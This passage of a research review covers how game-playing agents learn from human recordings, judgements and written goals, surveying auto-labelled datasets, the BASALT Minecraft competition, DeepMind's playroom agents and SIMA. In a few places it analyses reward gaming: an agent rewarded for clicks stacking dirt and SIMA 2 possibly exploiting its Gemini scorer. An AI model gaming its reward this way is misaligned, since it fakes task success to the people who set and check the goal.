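An agent that can only continue the play it sees is of limited use to someone who wants a specific task done, so several datasets from 2026 add written goals to recorded play. *EgoCS-400K* (2026), a dataset of Counter-Strike matches, argues for adding language on the related ground that passive videos with weak captions are no longer enough to train models that must connect words, actions and changes on the screen.

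Yue and colleagues had already asked a commercial model that understands video to watch stretches of play and suggest instructions the player could have been following, such as "move toward the skull gate". They acknowledge that this requires guessing the player's intent and that more than one answer can fit. In Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), *GameHorizon Suite*, the labels are much denser. The researchers recorded 100 experienced players for 5,000 hours in 21 games, and the labels cover the 4,341 hours that remained after they removed uninformative footage. A user may want to tell an agent to reload a weapon or to defend a bridge, so the dataset describes play on three timescales:

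- operations lasting 1 to 5 seconds
- goals lasting 1 to 2 minutes
- strategies lasting 5 to 8 minutes

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash writes all of these. It describes the short clips using the images and the recorded key presses, then groups neighbouring clips that belong to the same goal and describes the goal. It repeats this for strategies. Another part of the software enforces the time limits. A goal that a player drops after 20 seconds can't have its own label at the middle level, and neither can a stretch of play without any goal.

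The time limits seem to have heavily influenced the results. Each of the 21 games has one strategy for every four goals, to within rounding. People playing Minecraft, Valorant and Cyberpunk 2077 are unlikely to all organise their goals in fours, so many of the boundaries between strategies probably come from the procedure.

To support building the labels from the bottom up, Wang and colleagues report that four models matched a series of operations to the right goal 98.4% of the time. The models matched a goal to the right series of operations only 69.5% of the time, partly because there are many ways to pursue a goal. But Gemini had the operation labels as input when it wrote each goal label, so the 98.4% score shows only that the two sets of labels are consistent with each other, not that either correctly describes what the player was doing.

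Wang and colleagues also tested what the labels add. They asked the four models to choose a player's current or future actions from four options, with and without the labels:

| Information given to the models | Current actions | Future actions |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 44.5% | 34.6% |
| Images and the operation label | 58.6% | 34.8% |
| Images and all three labels | 60.0% | 41.8% |

The models received the labels as extra information during the test, so these results don't show whether training on the labels would produce a better agent. The labels may also reveal some of the answers. Gemini received the player's key presses when it described each operation, and the correct answer for the current action is a description of the same key presses. It wrote the longer labels after processing the whole clip, which would often include the future actions the models had to predict.

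Nearly all of the improvement on future actions came from two Gemini models, which gained 12.5 and 13.5 percentage points. Two Qwen models gained 0 and 2.5 points. The Gemini models may be better at planning from a goal, or they may be better at interpreting text written by a closely related model.

The same benchmark shows weaker transfer than NitroGen's own tests. On choosing current actions in the 21 games, NitroGen scored 22.0% and Open-P2P 24.4%, when guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 69.4%. The test doesn't suit the game-playing agents, since they can't answer questions and Wang and colleagues had to compare their key presses with the options. NitroGen's gamepad actions also had to be translated into keys. Still, a third agent, JARVIS-VLA, scored 54.2% on Minecraft recordings after training on similar data, but only 28.1% on the 21 games,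 which suggests that familiarity with the game matters a great deal.

### Dividing play by purpose

Zhang and colleagues object that fixed time limits can split one long goal or combine several short ones. In their own dataset, AceAction-5M, a new segment starts when the player's main objective or target appears to change. As before, a model that processes images and text identifies these changes and writes the descriptions. The dataset contains about 5,000 hours of play from 42 games, but more than 80% of the source recordings come from Counter-Strike, Valorant and Peacekeeper Elite, where the aim is usually to defeat other players. Only 113 of the roughly 5,180 source hours come from Minecraft.

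For movement, the labels use a form of hindsight relabelling. The model detects when a player arrives at a recognisable place, and the software cuts several clips of different lengths that all end there. The model then labels each clip as a journey to that place. This produces many useful examples of how to reach a place such as a bridge, including some from players who were only crossing it on the way to something else.

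Zhang and colleagues had two other models compare every description with the video and the key presses, and kept a sample only if both models approved it at every level. Eight people then inspected 500 of the remaining recordings, with at least two people checking each, and 95.8% of their assessments were positive. However, the paper includes no training experiment, so it is unknown how much the labels would improve an agent.

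The reviewers also couldn't know what the players had been thinking. They judged whether a description fitted the recording, and several descriptions could pass. For the four blocks of dirt in Minecraft, "stack four blocks of dirt" is accurate but gives no purpose. "Start building a hut" and "make a lookout post" each give one, and a reviewer could reasonably accept either. If the player was only passing the time, both would be wrong. An agent trained on such labels could still learn to build huts on request, because the label only needs to match the actions for that, not the player's reasons. But an assistant that used the same labels to guess what this player wants next might fetch wood for a roof the player doesn't want.

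The Game-TARS researchers tried to avoid this problem by recording players' reasons during play. They think a player's thoughts are nearly impossible to reconstruct accurately afterwards, so they asked players to think aloud and make at least three remarks a minute at important moments. Speech recognition turned the remarks into text, a language model cleaned them up and made them more logical, and software moved each one next to the action it seemed to explain.

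This is better evidence of purpose than a guess from silent video, but the method could make players seem more purposeful than they were. Someone who has to explain themselves three times a minute may make up goals to have something to say, and the language model may turn a vague remark into a plan. Researchers could use the unedited remarks to check automatic labels by giving a labelling model the silent video of a session and comparing the goals it infers with what the player said at the time.

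## Testing agents against human judgement: the BASALT tasks in Minecraft

Researchers can tell players what to do in a sentence or two, rather than guess their purpose from a recording, then train agents for the same task and ask people to judge the results. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest of this kind in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. It lies between free play and a game with a score. The players' recordings are task data because the players have an assigned task. But no formula defines success, so players must decide for themselves what makes a waterfall beautiful, for example.

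### Four tasks without a formula

| Task | What players had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a natural cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Build a pen with a gate beside a village house and put at least two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
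| House | Build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without harming the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the player's view when the recording ends serves as the photograph. The organisers deliberately left some of the wording open. They preferred houses that differed slightly from the existing ones but matched their style. They also explained that harming the village includes taking animals from someone else's pen, which a person writing a reward function could easily forget.

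Simple measures of success are easy to find, but an agent can easily game them. For example, people who built houses clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times each. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which describes the competition's dataset, suggests watching such numbers during training but warns against using them as goals. An agent rewarded for clicks could stack dirt for twelve minutes without building a house.

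Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft partly because in many other games the goal is clear from the game itself. In a typical Atari game, a player who doesn't pursue the goal soon dies or gets stuck, so a program driven only by curiosity can score well without any information about what people want. A Minecraft agent can wander indefinitely, so it needs that information from people.

### The clone that walked to waterfalls

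To give competitors a starting point, the organisers trained a behavioural clone on demonstrations of each task. The waterfall clone learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but it rarely made one. Shah and colleagues suggest this was because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

In recordings that the organisers collected a year later, the average waterfall attempt lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps. Suppose the player pours the water in one of those steps and the clone gives that action a probability of 1%. Raising this to 50% would help the clone make a waterfall, and would add 3.9 to the sum of log-probabilities that training maximises. The clone could gain just as much, without getting better at making waterfalls, by raising the probability of each of the other 1,679 actions from 70% to about 70.2%, perhaps by predicting slightly better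 how long people hold down the forward key.

With unlimited data and a large enough network, a clone would make both improvements. Its probability of pouring would still be low at every step, because players who have found a good cliff don't all pour at the same moment. If they pour at one step in 200 on average, a perfect clone has a 0.5% chance of pouring at each step and a 63% chance of pouring within the next ten seconds. If it always took the most probable action, it would never pour. A clone that underestimates the probability of pouring by a factor of ten has only a 10% chance of pouring within ten seconds, although its average log-probability per step is only 0.007 lower.

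The same thing can happen whenever a purpose depends on a few steps, such as closing the gate behind two cows. Training could give rare actions more weight, but this distorts their timing. If every pour is weighted 100 times as heavily, the perfect clone's probability of pouring rises from 0.5% to 33%, and the agent empties its bucket almost at once. Rarity is also a poor guide to importance, since accidental inputs are rare too.

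More data and a stronger network did not remove the problem. For the 2022 competition, the organisers took VPT, OpenAI's behavioural-cloning model for Minecraft, and trained it further on thousands of demonstrations. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, later scored its attempts in 11 worlds. None of the attempts ended with the agent facing a waterfall it had made.

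### What counted as a successful demonstration

The 2022 dataset contains 13,928 videos, with 361 hours of play and 26 million image-action pairs. Twenty contractors, paid $20 an hour, recorded most of it. The average cave search took one minute, and building the average house took six and a half.

Milani and colleagues report that 95% of the demonstrations succeeded, but they counted a recording as a success if the player chose to end it, rather than dying or running out of time. Ending the recording is useful evidence of what the player wanted, because it marks when the player considered the job done.

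However, the rule counts some failures as successes and some successes as failures. One cave search lasted less than two seconds and counts as a success, although the player probably pressed the key by accident. Another 67 count as failures, although the player found a cave, explored it, came out and went looking for more. Several players made a waterfall and then stared at it until the time ran out. Another player seems to have ignored the cave and made stone tools, so even task data can contain some play. Milani and colleagues estimate that such oddities make up less than 1% of the dataset, though they didn't check every video.

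### From judges' choices to a score

The organisers recruited 65 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and tested their knowledge of Minecraft. A judge watched two videos of the same task, starting from the same place, and chose the better one or called a draw. Judges also had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters and answer more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 comparisons. These covered 17 agents, including the cloning baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two of the organisers playing as human experts.

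TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, turned these choices into scores. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel explain in *TrueSkill* that each player has a hidden skill, s, and that performance varies around it from one game to the next. The better performance wins, unless the two are close enough for a draw. Ignoring draws, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (√2 b))

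where b is the standard deviation of a player's performance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in skill into a probability. With Microsoft's settings for the Xbox, new players start at 25 and b is about 4.2, so a player whose skill is 5.9 points higher wins 84% of the time.

The system keeps an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. The change is larger when the result is surprising or the estimate is uncertain. The BASALT organisers used the current ratings to choose pairs of videos whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty most.

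Like IRL, TrueSkill infers hidden values from people's choices, but the choices are the judge's instead of the player's. If a logistic curve replaces Φ, the formula becomes the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options. But TrueSkill gives each agent only one value per task, which doesn't show which of the agent's actions should change. Researchers address this by training reward models on human judgements of the behaviour itself.

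Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the scores in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, after adjusting them so that no single task dominated the average:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
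| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

People did far better than the agents on every task. The scores are relative to the other agents in the same competition, so they don't show how often an agent succeeded and can't be compared with scores from another year. Judges called a draw in 44% of the comparisons for the pen and the house and 28% for the cave, so many agents were hard to tell apart on the longer tasks.

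### Scripts, clones and learned rewards

The KAIROS team won in 2021 with an entry described in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). Competitors had only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task and four days of training time for all four tasks. The team found that this was too little for plain cloning, so it divided each task into steps by hand. A network trained on 81,888 labelled images recognised situations such as being inside a cave or having a good view of a waterfall, and a hand-written program used its output to choose the next step. The agent learned navigation from the demonstrations, and the team scripted most of the rest.

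Because the script always included pouring the water, the rare action was no longer a problem. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that KAIROS scored 2.81 for waterfalls, while no other team scored above 0.21. In the search for caves, where less could be scripted, KAIROS scored −0.23, about the same as the cloning baseline.

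The team in second place, obsidian, used an IRL method called IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function from demonstrations. The Q-function implies both a policy and a reward. Obsidian beat KAIROS on three of the four tasks and had the best score for caves. Its agent's network had a memory, which helped the agent stay near a waterfall it had just made and end the recording instead of wandering off. The top three teams' average scores (0.67, 0.61 and 0.55) were so close that another round of judging might have changed their order. IRL was therefore competitive in 2021, but this shows only that the policy was good, because nobody tested whether the implied reward matched what the demonstrators cared about.

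NotYourRL, the third-placed team, trained an explicit reward model. The team ran short of time to collect human judgements, so it generated preferences automatically. It ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, the agent's clips above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left the model out of its final entry. A network could probably get most of those comparisons right by recognising how smoothly people move, without learning anything about the tasks themselves. Shah and colleagues think that real human judgements would have made the reward model more useful.

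Two teams used real judgements in 2022. KAIROS returned and combined IQ-Learn with a reward learned from people's choices between videos, and KABasalt also worked on a reward model. Both scored slightly below the cloning baseline. This is weak evidence against learned rewards, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, and KABasalt spent much of its effort getting the software to work with VPT.

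The three leading entries in 2022 relied on scripts and imitation. GoUp adapted VPT for walking around, trained networks to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to the current one and copied what the person did next, for up to 128 steps before searching again. It scored higher on caves than any other program but did little better than the baseline on waterfalls.

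The third team, voggite, improved the clone by giving more weight to rare actions. It also wrote rules for what should follow certain actions. For example, after pouring water, the agent would start climbing down to take the picture. It scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for the baseline, but the two scored almost the same on the pen task. This fits the explanation that the clone neglected pouring, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weights and how much from the rules.

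Hand-built structure did well partly because the teams knew the four tasks in advance. A person can read "build a waterfall, then photograph it" and list the steps in order within minutes, whereas a program has to extract them from recordings in which nearly every action is walking or looking around. The judges' scores reflect both how well GoUp's programmers understood the instructions and what their agent learned. Because the scripts were written for those tasks, they would be of no use to a player who had decided to build a bridge.

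### What the judges noticed

Judges' answers to the specific questions show which parts of the instructions the agents missed. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but judges rated it much lower for its choice of location and the quality of its photographs. Counting waterfalls alone would have missed this difference. One judge preferred a player for managing to build a house but noted that "he failed to use the appropriate type of block".

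A reward for avoiding harm would favour an agent that stood still, so damage to the village needs to be weighed against what the agent achieved. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to do badly on every question except the one about harm, where it should do well because it achieves so little.

When both agents failed, the judges had to choose on other grounds. One favoured a player who "didn't finish the tasks but at least they seemed to know how to navigate". That is a sensible choice, but a reward model trained on many like it could learn to give more reward for navigating confidently than for completing a task such as building a waterfall.

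The judges were also interpreting instructions they had not written, and nobody in the competition had a practical use for what the agents built, such as a waterfall. Their scores measure how well an agent satisfied a typical reader of the instruction, who may not agree with the person who wrote it. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues accepted that judges might give too much weight to unimportant features, since competitors were supposed to aim for whatever the judges would prefer, but said this would matter more in real applications.

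### Mirror: following a predicted video

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested a method called Mirror on the BASALT worlds. It needs only video of people doing each task, without rewards or recorded key presses. A planner network predicts what the next 1.6 seconds should look like, and an inverse dynamics model infers which keys would produce the predicted images. To build the planner, the researchers started with a video model from NVIDIA, trained it on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft play from the VPT project, and then trained it further on videos of each BASALT task.

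The inverse dynamics model starts without any examples of what the keys do. The agent presses the keys that the model outputs, with some random variation, and records what happens. Even if the result looks nothing like the plan, the model can learn from it as a correct example of what those keys do. This resembles hindsight relabelling. If the agent reaches a cliff but fails to pour the water, the planner can keep predicting the pour from each new situation until a random key press produces it. The model then learns from that success.

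The program also guides the planner towards the task. At each prediction, it compares the planner's output with that of a version trained on broader recordings and exaggerates the difference. With the setting Ryu and colleagues used for BASALT, an event 100 times as common in the task videos as in the broader recordings becomes roughly ten times as likely as it would otherwise be. This should favour the rare events that distinguish making a waterfall from ordinary play. Ryu and colleagues report that without this guidance the planner often abandoned its goal after repeated failures.

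After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror had these success rates:

| Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror with recorded key presses | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning baseline (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror as the first method to succeed at the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone. It succeeded in four of 11 worlds (36%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. But the eight other learned methods they tested all scored zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also write that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks, but without recorded key presses it did so only on caves. It tied with GoUp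 on waterfalls and was far behind GoUp's scripts on houses.

These percentages leave out much of what BASALT was designed to test. For fairness, Ryu and colleagues replaced the judges with objective criteria. A waterfall counted if the agent placed the water and had it in view at the end, whether or not the waterfall was beautiful or the picture scenic. They also accepted the view at the time limit as the photograph, while the organisers had counted human demonstrations that ran out of time as failures. Such criteria can miss large differences in quality. GoUp succeeded at 91% of its houses, close to the 100% for people, but the judges in 2022 had given its houses a score of 1.11 and those of the two experts about 2.3.

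On the objective criteria, Mirror finds caves almost as well as people do, but on the other three tasks people do far better than any learned method in the comparison. The comparison doesn't include general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show how well the strongest agents of late 2026 would do.

Longer tasks still needed some structure written by hand. When Ryu and colleagues gave Mirror the hour-long task of finding a diamond, they wrote a program that chose the next of 16 smaller goals based on what the agent was carrying. With an inverse dynamics model trained on recorded key presses, the agent found a diamond in 5.5% of games, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4.

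*MineExplorer* (2026), a newer Minecraft benchmark, scores agents with rules and has people check those rules. Annotators watched videos of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting the tasks and judged whether it had really completed each milestone. They also looked for necessary steps that the task's designers had left out. This approach can catch a rule that gives credit for the wrong thing, but it works best for milestones that can be stated precisely, which is hard to do for "a scenic picture".

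## People instructing people in virtual worlds: DeepMind's playroom and SIMA

The BASALT organisers wrote four instructions and gave them to every player. Researchers can collect a much wider variety of goals by having one person make up an instruction on the spot and another carry it out. The recording then contains the goal in words, followed by the second person's attempt to achieve it. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, used this method first in a simulated playroom and later in commercial video games.

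### The setter and the solver

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, built a virtual L-shaped room whose dimensions, furniture and toys vary between episodes. Two people each control a robot that can move around and pick things up. The *setter* receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looks around, and types an instruction that suits the room. The *solver* tries to carry it out. The researchers wrote 24 prompts, some of which came with an extra request, such as referring to objects by colour. In 610,608 episodes averaging 55 seconds, setters typed 320,144 different messages.

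The solver's recordings are task data. The setter's part is closer to guided play, because the prompt limits what the setter can ask for but lets the setter choose the details.

A small part of the data came from people interacting freely. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) give three reasons for not relying on this alone, all of them expectations rather than results. People who play freely take simple abilities for granted, such as identifying an object, so their recordings may not teach these abilities well. They may also keep returning to a few favourite activities, and their behaviour may contain biases that an agent shouldn't copy. At Lynch and colleagues' robot desk, by contrast, free play had covered more situations than demonstrations of 18 fixed tasks, although DeepMind's prompts were much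 more open-ended than those tasks.

Even an instruction typed in advance can fail to capture what the setter had in mind. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted it. Abramson and colleagues count this as a success, though they think the setter probably meant the aeroplane.

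### Rewarding an agent for passing as a person

The 2020 agent was first trained by behavioural cloning, to imitate both setters and solvers. If a clone picks up the wrong toy, it may end up in a situation that the recordings rarely cover, and then make more mistakes. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

Abramson and colleagues therefore added *adversarial imitation*, a method closely related to IRL. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives a short run of the solver's images together with the instruction. It estimates the probability D that they came from a person rather than the agent. The agent practises in the room and receives the reward

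r = −ln(1 − D)

which is 2.3 when D is 0.9 and only 0.1 when D is 0.1. Because the agent earns this reward in situations it has reached by itself, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

This reward changes as the agent improves. If people reach a situation four times as often as the agent does, an ideal discriminator gives it a D of 0.8 and the reward is 1.6. Once the agent reaches every situation as often as people do, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 in all of them, so the reward contains no information about what people were trying to achieve. A perfect imitator would also reproduce people's clumsiness and lapses of attention, which Abramson and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of imitation in general.

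People watched recordings of several versions of the agent and judged whether each had done what the setter asked:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning with extra training tasks | 37% |
| The same, with adversarial imitation | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human instructions | 57% |
| People | Over 90% |

One of the extra training tasks was to decide whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. In the fourth row, half of the practice episodes replayed a real setter's behaviour, and the rest used instructions that the agent made up. Adversarial imitation added about 10 percentage points, and practising on real instructions added about another 10.

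In a simpler test, where the agent had to put a named object on a bed, an agent trained by adversarial imitation without cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour. The two agents with adversarial training were worse than the clones at predicting recorded human actions, but judges rated them more successful.

The discriminator learned something about instructions. When the agent followed an instruction to put a white robot on the bed, its reward rose as it found and placed the toy. The discriminator gave little reward for the same images after the researchers changed the colour in the instruction.

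By 2021, the team had stopped using adversarial imitation. Abramson and colleagues switched to a virtual house with several rooms, collected five-minute episodes totaling nearly three years, with 778,808 different instructions, and trained a new agent by cloning and the image-matching task. Setters judged it successful over 70% of the time, about 75% of the success rate of human solvers. This shows that a fairly capable agent didn't need adversarial imitation, but because the data and the network had also changed, it doesn't rule out that adversarial imitation would have helped.

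### Marking moments of progress and error

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues trained the agent on people's judgements as well as their demonstrations:

1. They trained a clone on recordings of people instructing people.
2. People gave the clone instructions and questions in live five-minute sessions.
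3. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or a mistake.
4. A reward model learned to predict these judgements.
5. The agent practised to increase the predicted reward, while continuing to clone human behaviour.

If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters were supposed to mark progress when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and placed the duck on the shelf, and a mistake if the solver picked up something else or knocked over other objects. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, which also included sessions between two people and sessions where a person could take over from a failing agent.

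BASALT's judges compared two finished videos of the same task. That is harder when every session has its own rooms and instructions, so Abramson and colleagues compared two moments from the same recording. The reward model gives a number U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the probability that a rater prefers the later one is

P(t₂ preferred to t₁) = σ(U(x≤t₂) − U(x≤t₁))

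Here x≤t is the recording up to time t, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference into a probability. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. If U rises by 2 when the solver picks up the duck, the model gives an 88% probability that a rater prefers the later moment.

When all the marks between two moments are positive, training increases this probability. When they are all negative, it increases the probability of the opposite preference, and when they are mixed, it skips the pair. If there are no marks, training penalizes changes in U. The researchers also created bad examples by pairing some recordings with the wrong instruction or the wrong reply.

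The agent's reward at each step is the change in U:

rₜ = U(x≤t₊₁) − U(x≤t)

Without discounting, these changes add up to U at the end minus U at the start. If picking up the duck raises U and dropping it lowers U by the same amount, an agent can't earn extra reward by doing both repeatedly.

For practice, the program recreated a recorded session's starting layout and replayed the human setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. In live tests, people judged the trained agent successful 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human solvers and significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone. It also finished faster. In an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation-only agent.

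The team also repeated the process for a single task, building towers. They collected 55,000 new sessions, trained an agent, used that agent to collect another 66,000, and trained again. The second agent scored higher than people did on this task.

### What the marks add to demonstrations

A clone copies people's mistakes too. Raters can mark progress and errors separately, including errors that agents make but people seldom do. Their marks also show which moments matter. A five-minute session contains thousands of small movements, and raters made an average of 14 marks per session. The waterfall clone in BASALT neglected pouring because pouring was one action among so many, but a rater could have marked it directly.

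The marks can also reflect preferences that the instruction leaves out. Someone who asks for a duck on a shelf doesn't usually add that the other toys should stay upright. Here, though, that preference came partly from the researchers, who had told the raters to count knocking things over as a mistake. The raters also judged from the setter's words and the solver's view, so if they had watched the solver lift the keyboard, they might have marked progress without knowing that the setter wanted the aeroplane.

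The live tests are therefore particularly useful evidence, because the person who gave the instruction also judged the result. In these tests, a reward learned from one group's marks led to behaviour that satisfied other people, at least for requests that people made up for a study. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six automatic tests did well on those tests but poorly on 162 scenarios from real sessions, which suggests that the human marks covered much more of what setters ask for.

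The marks also have limits. Raters tend to judge what is happening at the moment, so an agent may avoid steps that usually look like mistakes even when a longer plan requires them. For instance, it may have to take several toys out of a box to reach the one at the bottom. The guidelines also gave a positive mark for a relevant question, such as "The white or the red one?", but a replayed setter can't answer it. The gains were larger for movement than for language.

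### Moving the method into commercial games

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 3D games and research environments with an agent called SIMA. The games included No Man's Sky, where players explore planets, and Goat Simulator 3, where they control a goat. Some participants played freely and labelled the recordings afterwards, while others worked as setters and solvers. SIMA takes images and a written instruction, and produces key presses and mouse movements. The researchers concentrated on instructions that can be completed in less than about ten seconds.

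An agent can seem to follow instructions when it is only doing the obvious thing. If a carrot and a knife lie on a cutting board, it may cut the carrot without using the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore trained another agent without language for comparison. They also made SIMA follow instructions more closely by computing its choices with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference, much as Mirror's planner did for the BASALT tasks.

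Research environments could check success directly. Commercial games usually don't report whether a player has completed an arbitrary instruction, so the team used software to read on-screen messages or asked expert players, usually five per video, to judge videos. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, the agent without language 11%, and experienced players 60%.

The players scored low partly because the judging was strict. Judges were supposed to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions, even if the player then carried out the instruction. One person failed the "recharge the mining beam" task, apparently for opening the starship menu first. This rule helps test whether an agent obeys promptly, but it penalises looking around, which is a large part of how people play.

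*SIMA 2* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's SIMA team, describes a successor to SIMA built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Most of its training data again came from people. The team notes that labels added after free play aren't causally tied to the player's intent, while a setter's instruction always comes before the solver's actions. But the agent was also trained on internal reasoning that Gemini wrote afterwards for a small set of recordings, and that reasoning isn't causally tied to the player's intent either.

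The team then trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Some tasks came from participants, who explored saved game situations and suggested things to do there. The researchers created others by searching recordings for completed goals and pairing them with earlier situations, which is another use of hindsight relabelling.

### Unfamiliar games and first-time players

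In the games it was trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced players. People and agents had the same time limits, some only three seconds long, so people sometimes failed only because they reacted too slowly.

The team ran a harder test in two games that were not part of SIMA 2's gameplay training, Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. In each, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts in 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, compared with two for the first SIMA.

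The researchers also recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The *SIMA 2* report describes the agent as approaching their level, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People usually failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored badly. People also learned the basics within two or three tasks, so their first attempts are a poor guide to how they would do after ten minutes.

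Minecraft was more familiar to the agent than to these players because Gemini had already learned about the game from other data. ASKA is a fairer test because it came out only in 2024.

### When a model sets the tasks and scores the attempts

SIMA 2 can also practise a new game without human demonstrations of it. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable, based on what is visible in the game. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100 for completing it without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The task-setting model can use the agent's results to choose which skills need more practice.

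The researchers tested the scoring separately on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries or sleeping in a shelter. Over several rounds of training, the agent's scores rose above 50 across the set and sometimes exceeded those of human recordings.

These scores partly reflect what people want, since the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results agreed with human preferences between pairs of recordings, though only on a small dataset. Someone who asks an agent to gather berries probably wants roughly what Gemini rewards. But the agent trained on the same kind of score used to measure its improvement, so its score could rise because it got better at gathering berries or because it found behaviour that Gemini scores too highly. Fresh judgements from people who had given the instructions, as in the 2022 playroom tests, would help to distinguish these explanations.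 A score above a human player's is also hard to interpret, because Gemini's scoring penalises wandering before picking the berries, much as the first SIMA's judges did.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* includes an early example of how average scores can hide errors. Abramson and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people would judge an episode successful. Its predicted success rates for different agents accounted for 92% of the variation in the success rates judged by people. But on individual episodes by the best agent, its accuracy was only 62%, with successes and failures weighted equally, when guessing would give 50%. Such a network can help researchers choose between agents, but an agent that trains on its scores for individual attempts will often learn from wrong ones. Gemini is a much more capable judge, but researchers would need to check its individual scores in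 the same way.

When Gemini also proposes the tasks, they may not be ones that any person wants done. Practising them can still be useful, as it was for the robots that generated their own play. But the tasks reflect Gemini's estimate of what is achievable or useful for training, so they aren't evidence of which goals a person would choose in the same game.

A game program can replace the judge when success depends on facts the program records. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt parts of missions from the crime game Grand Theft Auto V as 150 tasks with automatic checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 70.9% of the tasks, and people completed 89.8%. The model did as well as people at walking to a destination, but it evaded pursuers in only 25% of attempts, compared with 81% for people. By default, the 3D game paused while the model chose its next action, which made the test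 easier than playing in real time.

Chen and colleagues can also use the same checks as training rewards, without needing a model to judge the results. This suits missions because the game's designers have already chosen the goals. It works less well for requests such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", an example from the first SIMA report, because the person who asked would have to judge the result.

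## Assistants that infer what a player is building

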